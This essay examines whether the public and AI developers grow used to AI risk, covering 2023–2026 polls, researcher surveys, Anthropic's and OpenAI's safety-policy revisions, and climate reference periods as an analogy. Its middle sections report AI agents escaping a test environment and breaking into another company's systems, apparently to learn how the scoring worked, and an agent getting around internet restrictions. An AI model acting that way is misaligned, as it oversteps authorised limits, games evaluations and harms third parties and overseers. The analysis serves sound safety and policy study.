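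In YouGov's polling, concern about AI causing human extinction dipped and then recovered. The first result comes from *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and YouGov asked again in November 2023. Later figures come from MarketingProfs, YouGov in 2025 and YouGov (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
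| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The smaller samples have a margin of error of about 4 points, so both the fall and the recovery are probably real. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026.

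Habituation could explain the fall in concern and a new shock its recovery, but people may simply have worried more when AI was in the news. Pew's figures for the same years also show no dip.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

Pew's latest survey ended in June, just before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Polls taken since then give conflicting evidence on whether such incidents changed many people's views. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. This was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but a three-point change could easily be due to chance.

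Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, and that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The second figure is far above YouGov's 45 percent, but YouGov asked about the end of the human race, a stronger claim than a threat to survival, and 18 percent of its respondents chose "not sure".

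In September 2026, YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Some of the increase came from liberals, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had lived with AI for the same three years, so party politics is a more likely explanation for the difference than habituation.

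### Britain and other countries

The British government's tracker, run for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed between 4,225 and 4,947 adults online in each of four waves: late 2021, summer 2022, August 2023 and summer 2024. It asked people for one word to describe how they felt about AI. According to DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the number who wrote "scary" rose from 292 in 2022 to 444 in 2024, and the number who wrote "worried" rose from 171 to 289. These are counts rather than percentages, and some of the increase may come from more people having heard of AI, but they don't suggest that the public had relaxed. Between the 2023 and 2024 waves, the share who used chatbots at least monthly in their private lives rose from 34 to 40 percent.

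In the tracker's 2024 wave, 43 percent of respondents also expected AI to be good for society, while 33 percent expected it to be bad. A newer DSIT survey began in November 2025 and has no earlier wave for comparison. Internationally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, but anxiety rose too.

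### Do people worry less once they use AI?

People who use AI often view it more favorably. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 27 percent of weekly users expected AI to harm society, compared with 47 percent of all respondents. Weekly users made up 32 percent of the sample, which implies a figure of about 56 percent for everyone else. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, which could explain the whole difference.

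People who say they know more about AI tend to worry more, at least about extinction. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent overall. Reading about the dangers may have worried them, or they may have read more because they were already worried. Nationally, familiarity and worry have recently risen together. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, while Americans' views of AI got worse.

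Comparing users and non-users every year doesn't solve the problem either, because people move between the groups. Suppose two users rate their worry at 1 and 3 out of 10, and three non-users rate theirs at 4, 6 and 8. If the non-user at 4 starts using AI, the average rises from 2 to 2.7 among users and from 6 to 7 among non-users, although nobody has changed their mind.

Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, starting before those people used AI. Pew could partly do this, since all its respondents belong to a standing panel, but McClain and Park report only averages for each year.

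### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction), was 5 percent in all three surveys.

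The unchanged median of 5 percent is weak evidence that researchers' views stayed the same. The number of respondents grew from 352 to 738 to 2,778, and the 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so the views of any particular group could have changed without changing the median. Respondents also tend to choose round numbers, and if many answer exactly 5 percent, the answers above and below can shift considerably without moving the median.

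Researchers' estimates of AI risk varied more with the wording of the question than they did over seven years. In 2022 and 2023, some researchers were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked for the probability that this would happen because humans failed to control AI, and their median was 10 percent, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely.

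Between the last two surveys, researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5 percent. This could mean that they had got used to the danger, but the estimate was for outcomes if such machines ever arrive, and an earlier date raises that risk only if people need the extra time to prepare. All three surveys predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

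Some experts question how seriously to take these numbers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis. Melanie Mitchell, who was invited but did not respond, suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard are more likely to reply. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3 percent of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5 percent, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about surveillance.

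### How a stable answer can hide drift

Surveys show that Americans as a whole have not grown less worried as AI became familiar, but the surveys don't show whether worry has kept up with the danger. Worry in Pew's surveys has stayed flat since 2023, which is what the earlier model of a moving reference point predicts when a risk rises steadily.

We would also expect this if people's fears in 2023 were about future AI and the technology then developed roughly as they had imagined. Some evidence goes against this explanation. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which should have raised their estimates of the danger if they thought faster progress was riskier.

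Another limitation of Pew's question is that it asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so it can miss a decline in both. Someone whose concern falls from 8 to 4 and whose excitement falls from 4 to 2 will still be "more concerned than excited". The percentages could therefore stay the same even if the public had become emotionally numb to AI.

Gary King and colleagues (2004) developed anchoring vignettes, a method for detecting when people use the same rating scale differently. Respondents rate their own situation and a shared set of short, invented cases. In one application, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. The order reversed once the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the invented cases.

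The cases could equally stay fixed from one year to the next. Suppose a woman rates her concern from 1 to 5 in two surveys:

| What she rates | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 3 | 3 |
| Case A: a system that drafts emails and sometimes gets facts wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Case B: a system that breaks into another company's computers during a test | 4 | 2 |

She rated AI in general 3 in both years, but it ranked between cases A and B in 2023 and above both in 2026. Her 3 now means something worse than case B, which she used to rate 4. Without the two cases, this change would not be visible. If her ratings of A and B had stayed at 2 and 4, her unchanged 3 would probably mean what it meant before.

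The method assumes that people apply the scale to the cases as they do to AI in general, and that everyone understands the cases the same way. The second assumption may fail for AI, because a reader in 2023 might have taken case B for science fiction, while a reader in 2026 might remember it from the news.

A lower rating for case B could also have several causes. She may now use the number 4 for worse things, feel less fear, or have good evidence that such break-ins do little damage. To tell these apart, a survey could ask how likely case B is to cause serious harm and whether a company should be allowed to release such a system. If she became willing to allow the release with no new benefit and no change in her estimate of the harm, that would be upward drift. None of the trends above has been adjusted with vignettes, so they may reflect a shifted scale.

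### Worry and acceptance

Concern is also a poor guide to what people will tolerate. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates this result, since voters could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably put that first. Still, the gap resembles the mismatch between stated odds and actual choices in the experiments on rare events.

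People also keep using AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 24 percent used them daily. This use is weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk they accept, because the risk would be almost the same if any one person stopped. Approving an AI agent's commands is closer to accepting a risk, but users who click "yes" may not have read the request.

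Support for regulation is better evidence, and it doesn't suggest that the public is tolerant of AI risk. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Perceived risk seems to be connected to these preferences. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey of Americans, perceptions of AI's risks and trust in government, AI companies and AI systems predicted support for regulation (Pauketat, *2025 End of Year Summary*, 2026). AIMS ran in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the main change it reports is an increase in moral concern for AI systems themselves between 2021 and 2023.

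People can favour slowing AI development and still accept more risk than they once did. Someone who would have wanted a complete halt in 2023, had she known what AI would be able to do by 2026, may now want only a slower pace. To detect this shift, pollsters would have to ask the same people every year what chance of catastrophe would make them oppose releasing a new system.

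## The argument that AI developers accept more risk with each release

The public can worry about AI, but a few companies decide which systems to build and release. The argument that these companies accept a little more danger each time has five premises:

1. AI systems become more capable, and companies deploy them more widely, in a series of steps.
2. Developers judge each step against the last one they accepted.
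3. When a step causes no disaster, the next one seems less dangerous to them.
4. They come to accept more risk, and neither evidence of safety nor larger benefits justify the rise.
5. No fixed limit corrects it.

If all five are true, accepted risk drifts upward. But the argument has a gap, because uneventful releases lower perceived risk without necessarily raising accepted risk. Accepted risk rises only if the company also raises its limit, for example by treating its last release as the new standard.

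### Is AI changing too fast for drift?

An obvious objection is that AI is changing too fast for anyone to overlook. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data from Anthropic for about 11 weeks in autumn 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

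AI changes so quickly that developers probably notice, but the level of risk they accept can drift anyway, as in the earlier model of a moving reference point. Frequent releases also make each step smaller. If capability doubles in a year through equal percentage gains, two releases would each raise it by about 41 percent, while twelve would each raise it by about 6 percent.

Risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to capability, though. A 6 percent improvement could allow a model to break into a well-defended network for the first time, and developers would probably notice that. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea that developers drift into accepting more risk through many barely visible steps than against the idea that they do so through a few visible steps, each of which seems tolerable compared with the last.

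### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a new system adds to what existing systems already pose. Suppose a company may release any system that is at most 5 percent riskier than existing ones. After 20 releases, the risk can be 2.65 times its original level (1.05²⁰), and after 50 it can be 11.5 times that level, without any release breaking the rule. If the company always compared new systems with those of 2023, the same rule would limit the total increase to 5 percent.

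Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to consider other developers' risks, though no current framework from either company contains a 5 percent rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve.

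*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's clause on safeguards. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection, this could "significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm", and OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". One condition is that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

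Requiring a company to stay safer than its rival limits the damage, because the company can lower its safety standards only after the rival does. If every developer obeyed this rule, none could start the decline. A careless developer without such a rule could start it, and the others could then lower their standards to just above that developer's level.

Developers have a good case for judging marginal risk, the risk their own actions add. Suppose five developers each independently impose a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 4.9 percent. If one stops, the total falls only to about 3.9 percent, so that developer should weigh the one-point reduction against the benefits it gives up. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

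But all five can reason this way, and then the total stays at 4.9 percent. By using the word "unavoidably" in its definition, Anthropic also assumes that rivals' risks don't depend on what it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that his company pulls others towards safer practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race for capability as well as safety. If he is right, Anthropic is partly responsible for some of the risk it treats as background.

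Both clauses compare a company with its rivals, so they are only indirect evidence that developers judge each model against their own last release. Some of Anthropic's other rules work against a moving comparison:

- Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even when Anthropic adds little to the industry's total.
- One threshold concerns models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. To judge what a team would need without the model, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that adds little to last year's could still cross this threshold.

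### What developers learn from earlier models

Companies use experience with old models as evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies throughout their behaviour. One argument relies on experience with prior Anthropic models. The others rely on deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and direct tests of their behaviour.

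Developers can legitimately use the safety record of old models to judge new ones, provided the new models resemble the old ones. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

Nobody seems to have measured whether uneventful releases make developers more relaxed than the evidence warrants. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, suggest that development teams may neglect unprecedented outcomes because they plan around harms that come easily to mind. Their paper is a literature review that applies general findings to AI, and they propose experiments to test whether the biases operate as they expect.

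The premise that the steps are quiet also fits 2026 badly. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Claude models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

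How people interpret near misses matters. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the Claude incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter. NASA's engineers likewise became less worried about damaged O-rings once they could explain the damage. Anthropic's explanation may have been partly correct, but a badly configured test doesn't explain why a model attacked a stranger's computer when it could.

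### Looser commitments

The best evidence for drift is that Anthropic weakened its main safety promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety work fell behind.

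Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with separate plans for Anthropic and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections, and it says it may also pause in other cases.

This raised the level of risk the policy formally allows, but it doesn't look much like habituation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. A long internal campaign for one big revision is nearly the opposite of a change that nobody notices. The revision also doesn't meet the definition of upward drift, which requires many small decisions, unless it was the last in a series.

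GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the two reasons Anthropic gave for replacing its old policy. First, Anthropic couldn't control the total risk while other companies carried on developing AI. Second, the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The second reason is about a badly designed rule and has little to do with getting used to danger.

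Some people dispute how much changed. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter replies that the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that a company's ability to rewrite a promise doesn't make the promise conditional. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment.

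The other main example is GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. It began releasing Astra two days later, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI was evidently willing to release a more dangerous model than any it had released before. But under its framework, the test is whether the safeguards on a particular release reduce the risk enough, so a restricted version of a more dangerous model could carry no more risk than an unrestricted version of an older one. The release is evidence of drift only if the restrictions work less well than OpenAI believes or if OpenAI required less of them than it once would have.

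Larger benefits or better safeguards might justify a rise in accepted risk, and developers can point to some safety progress. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October it completed a goal, due in January 2027, of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme.

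The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says developers lack clear methods for deciding what level of risk is acceptable and linking it to what a model can do. Without such a level, neither critics nor companies can show whether accepting more risk with each release is justified. The companies also weigh the benefits themselves, and they earn money from releasing the models.

### Pauses and withheld models

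Developers also became more cautious at several points in 2026, which is hard to explain if they had grown used to the danger. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the company paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

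According to Amodei, no incident prompted Anthropic's biggest step. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

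Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's training delay. Nobody outside the company knew the original training date, so outsiders can't check the delay, and Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November as it prepared to sell shares to the public. But the writer believes some delay did occur, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

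Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models also rose during the year, from "very low" to "low". A company that had stopped noticing danger would be unlikely to raise its own estimate. However, Anthropic continued to deploy models at the higher rating, so it may also have come to accept more risk.

The pauses are similarly ambiguous. They show that developers still react to a fright, as the students on the virtual road did after an accident, but a company can react strongly and then resume at a higher level of risk than before. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, released Astra on 3 September and was pausing again before the end of the month. We can't tell from the dates alone whether its caution wore off or whether it fixed the July problems and then ran into a different one.

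### Do fixed limits correct the drift?

Thresholds in company frameworks could stop accepted risk from rising if companies leave them unchanged. These frameworks are voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they differ in how they define thresholds and in whether they commit a company to measures such as pausing development. Legal limits are harder for a developer to change than its own thresholds.

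Anthropic's thresholds for AI that does AI research are a useful test of this argument. The company's earlier policy had a separate threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model hadn't crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the current version has no such threshold.

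Anthropic removed the old threshold but kept one of the requirements that crossing it would have triggered, which was to explain how the company had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It had already promised such a report for every much more capable model, and its regular Risk Reports now cover the subject whether or not a model crosses a threshold.

The remaining threshold is higher. It is met if, for example, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes.

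In November, Anthropic declared this threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models", not on what current models had done. In an assessment published a day earlier, the company had said that its newest model probably didn't meet the threshold.

This is evidence that the threshold still works as a warning. Anthropic reported the crossing nine days before its shares began trading, when it had an obvious reason to avoid bad news, although it also had a legal duty to be candid with investors. But a crossing now has milder consequences. Under the current policy, it requires an outside review if the published Risk Report leaves out important information, and Anthropic must delay development only if a condition about its competitors also holds. The worry was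 that severe consequences would lead Anthropic to hide a crossing, and the company has reduced that incentive partly by weakening the consequences.

### Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues offer the most developed argument that AI companies are normalizing deviance in Vaughan's sense. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters and look for each in AI development:

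- **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that a launch is dangerous.
- **False assurance from prior success.** People treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety.
- **Structural secrecy.** Departments divide up the work, so warnings don't reach the people who decide.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Regulators come to depend on the companies they are supposed to check.

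*Challenger* illustrates the first two. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators had for years handled small faults with informal workarounds. When a relief valve stuck open, their instruments gave contradictory readings that their training hadn't covered. Before two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, engineers had gradually given a piece of the plane's flight software more authority while letting it depend on a single sensor. They judged each change acceptable, and Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

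The comparison with Boeing is the most convincing part of the argument, because AI companies largely write their own safety rules, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Barkett and colleagues claim that each generation of AI deployed without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for, but they cite a 2021 paper, published before ChatGPT existed. They also mention the Hugging Face attack in discussing false assurance, although OpenAI reported it publicly and stopped some of its training afterwards.

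They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often those mechanisms lead to failure. Like the accident reports discussed earlier, the cases leave out companies that faced the same pressures and had no accident. It would help to compare the 737 MAX with aircraft that were developed under similar pressure and flew safely.

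Barkett and colleagues propose testing their theory by examining how companies revise their safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive. Anthropic's record of changes allows a rough version of this test. The table leaves out versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mostly clarified or redefined thresholds.

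| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and act independently no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. Full assessments may be six months apart instead of three. | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
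| 2.2, May 2025 | Security measures need not stop sophisticated insiders. | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. | Anthropic must disclose when it has removed information. |

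Anthropic's promises about what it will refuse to do have mostly become weaker, while its promises about what it will report have become stronger. Some of the changes seem to reflect learning. Anthropic extended the interval between assessments in 2024 because it thought the old one led to rushed work, although it had also just missed the three-month deadline by three days. The largest change, in February 2026, was openly a response to competition.

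That shows a weakness in the test. A company might loosen its rules after a rival's launch because it has got used to the danger, or because it is afraid of falling behind even though it is fully aware of the danger.

### Telling habituation apart from other causes

Habituation, competition, commercial incentive and learning can each lead a company to accept something it once refused. The cause affects what is likely to happen before the change and what might reverse it.

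| Cause | What should come just before a limit rises | If rivals verifiably slow down | If equally expert newcomers judge the same release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A series of similar releases | The old limit doesn't return by itself. | They are more cautious than people who worked on earlier releases. |
| Competition | A rival's launch or sudden progress | The old limit returns. | They agree, if they take the same rivals into account. |
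| Commercial incentive | A share sale or a large contract | The limit stays high while there is money to earn. | They are more cautious if they have no financial stake. |
| Learning | New test results or better safeguards | Nothing changes. | They agree once they have read the evidence. |

These causes rarely occur separately. Within about three months in autumn 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, competing with OpenAI, responding to incidents and learning about its own acceleration.

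An experiment could better test whether repeated releases without disaster lead people to accept more risk. Researchers could recruit qualified reviewers with no financial stake in any AI company and give them all the same file on a new model, including information about rivals. Half would first review ten earlier models, one after another, and learn that each release had caused no disaster. The other half would read a summary of the same safety record. Every reviewer would then estimate the new model's chance of causing serious harm and decide whether to allow its release. If the first group approved the release more often despite giving the same estimates, repetition would have raised the risk they accept. If they also gave lower estimates, repetition would have made the model seem less dangerous.

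Researchers could also show some reviewers the risk of the previous release and others the company's original limit. If the first group approved more releases, that would be direct evidence that developers' habit of comparing with the last model, if they have one, affects their decisions.

Researchers may soon be able to study habituation in real decisions at AI companies. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who stay might get used to the danger as easily as staff do. If Anthropic replaced some of them at random after each release, researchers could compare the newcomers' judgments with those of the evaluators who stayed.

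## Fixed and rolling reference periods in climate statistics

Climate scientists have to choose what to compare the present with, as AI developers do when they judge a new model. They use both fixed reference periods, which never move, and rolling references, which move forward at intervals or follow the current state. Because they have measured the warming, they can calculate how much of it each comparison leaves out.

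### Climate normals

A climate normal is an average of weather records over a standard 30-year period. Forecasters compare a month with the normal when they call it unusually warm or wet. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for calculating normals. According to WMO (2017), meteorologists chose 30 years mainly because they had only 30 years of data to summarise at the time.

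People use climate normals as a benchmark for measuring change and as a rough forecast, since a town's average July temperature is a reasonable guess at next July's. In a stable climate, one reference period is enough for both purposes. In a warming climate, an old average is too cool to be a good forecast, but a recent one makes a poor benchmark because it already includes some of the warming.

In 2015 WMO's members agreed to use two reference periods. The working normal covers the most recent 30 years ending in a year that ends in 0, so it moves every ten years and is now 1991–2020. They kept 1961–1990 for measuring long-term change. According to PreventionWeb's *Scientists urge more frequent updates*, the proposal was to keep 1961–1990 until there was a compelling scientific case for changing it. Under the old rules, standard normals did not overlap, so the official normal in 2020 would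 still have been 1961–1990.

Updating the climate normal every ten years is a compromise. Annual updates would give the best forecasts, but the WMO considered them impractical for many countries. The WMO also notes that 10 to 12 years of data predict most averages and totals about as well as 30 years do.

Suppose the climate warms steadily by 0.2°C a decade. The periods 1961–1990 and 1991–2020 begin 30 years apart, so their averages differ by 0.6°C. A year that is 1.0°C above the first average is 0.4°C above the second. A year that is 0.5°C above the first is 0.1°C below the second, so forecasters could correctly call it either warm or slightly cool, depending on the period they use.

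With the same steady warming, a typical year is 0.31°C above the working normal just after an update and 0.49°C above it just before the next. The difference stays in this range however long the warming continues, much as the gap levelled off in the earlier model of a moving reference point. The WMO asks weather services to state prominently which normal they use and to explain each update.

### Why the Paris goals use 1850–1900

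In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming to well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement doesn't specify which years count as pre-industrial. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses 1850–1900.

The IPCC uses 1850–1900 as a proxy for pre-industrial conditions because it is the earliest period with enough thermometer readings, from land and ships, to estimate a global average temperature. Factories were already burning coal by then, but the resulting error is probably small. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world had warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900, and it couldn't rule out zero warming.

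A limit on total warming needs a fixed reference period. If governments measured warming against the average of the previous 30 years, a steady rise of 0.2°C per decade would register as about 0.3°C, however long it continued. To reach 1.5°C on that measure, the world would have to warm by almost 1°C every decade.

### What counts as a marine heatwave?

A marine heatwave is a period when the sea is unusually warm. In *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023) describe a heatwave that began in the northeast Pacific in 2013, when an area more than three times the size of Texas warmed by nearly 3°C. Over 18 months the warm water spread along the coast from Alaska to Mexico. Seabirds starved, and stocks of Pacific cod collapsed.

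The most common definition of a marine heatwave, from Alistair Hobday and colleagues (2016), is a period of at least five days when the sea temperature stays above the 90th percentile for that place and time of year. Researchers usually calculate the percentile from 1982–2011, the first full 30 years of satellite records, and keep it fixed. Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues report in *Baseline matters* that more than 800 studies have adopted this framework. Of the first 100 search results they checked for marine heatwaves, 96 used only a fixed reference.

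As the sea warms, it exceeds a fixed threshold more often, even if its temperature becomes no more variable. If daily temperatures follow a bell curve, the share of days above the threshold is:

share = 1 − Φ(1.28 − w/σ)

Here w is the warming since the reference period, σ is the standard deviation of temperature for the time of year, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table assumes σ is 1°C at sea and 4°C on land, which puts the thresholds about 1.3°C and 5°C above average. These are close to the typical sizes Amaya and colleagues give for marine and land heatwaves. The table ignores the five-day rule.

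| Warming since the reference period | Sea: days above the threshold | Sea: days at least twice as far above average | Land: days above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1°C | 39% | 6% | 15% |
| 2°C | 76% | 29% | 22% |
| 3°C | 96% | 67% | 30% |

If heatwaves are defined against a fixed reference period, nearly every day at sea counts as one after 3°C of warming, so the label no longer distinguishes one week from another. Climate scientists call this saturation. It happens more slowly on land because land temperatures vary more. Compute thresholds in AI law face a similar problem as more models exceed them.

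### The case for a rolling reference

Michael Jacox pointed out in 2019 that a fixed reference also makes it harder to see what else caused a particular heatwave, because global warming accounts for a growing share of every one. In 2023 he and Amaya, with other members of a marine task force at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), proposed keeping the term "marine heatwave" for temperatures that are extreme by recent standards and calling the combination of heatwaves and long-term warming "total heat exposure". Marine scientists call their method a shifting baseline, but unlike shifting baseline syndrome, it is deliberate.

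Their main example is the Gulf of Maine. An official report using a fixed reference said the gulf had been in a marine heatwave for more than 80 percent of 2021. A fisheries manager could have taken this to mean that short bursts of extreme heat kept returning, and missed that the gulf had also been warming by more than 0.3°C a decade. Fishers can sit out a short heatwave by staying in port, but steady warming may require them to find new fishing grounds, permits and gear. From 2023, the report team used a rolling reference for heatwaves and separately reported temperatures against the fixed one.

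Amaya and colleagues also worry that the public may become desensitized to the danger if scientists keep describing the sea as extremely warm. This is plausible, given how people respond to repeated warnings, but they cite no evidence that it has happened with marine heatwaves.

### The case for keeping the fixed one

Six weeks later, a reply in *Nature*, *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up* (2023), argued that a rolling reference could give the false impression that extreme temperatures and the damage they cause will hardly change. It said that a fixed reference reflects the increasingly frequent and devastating effects on marine life.

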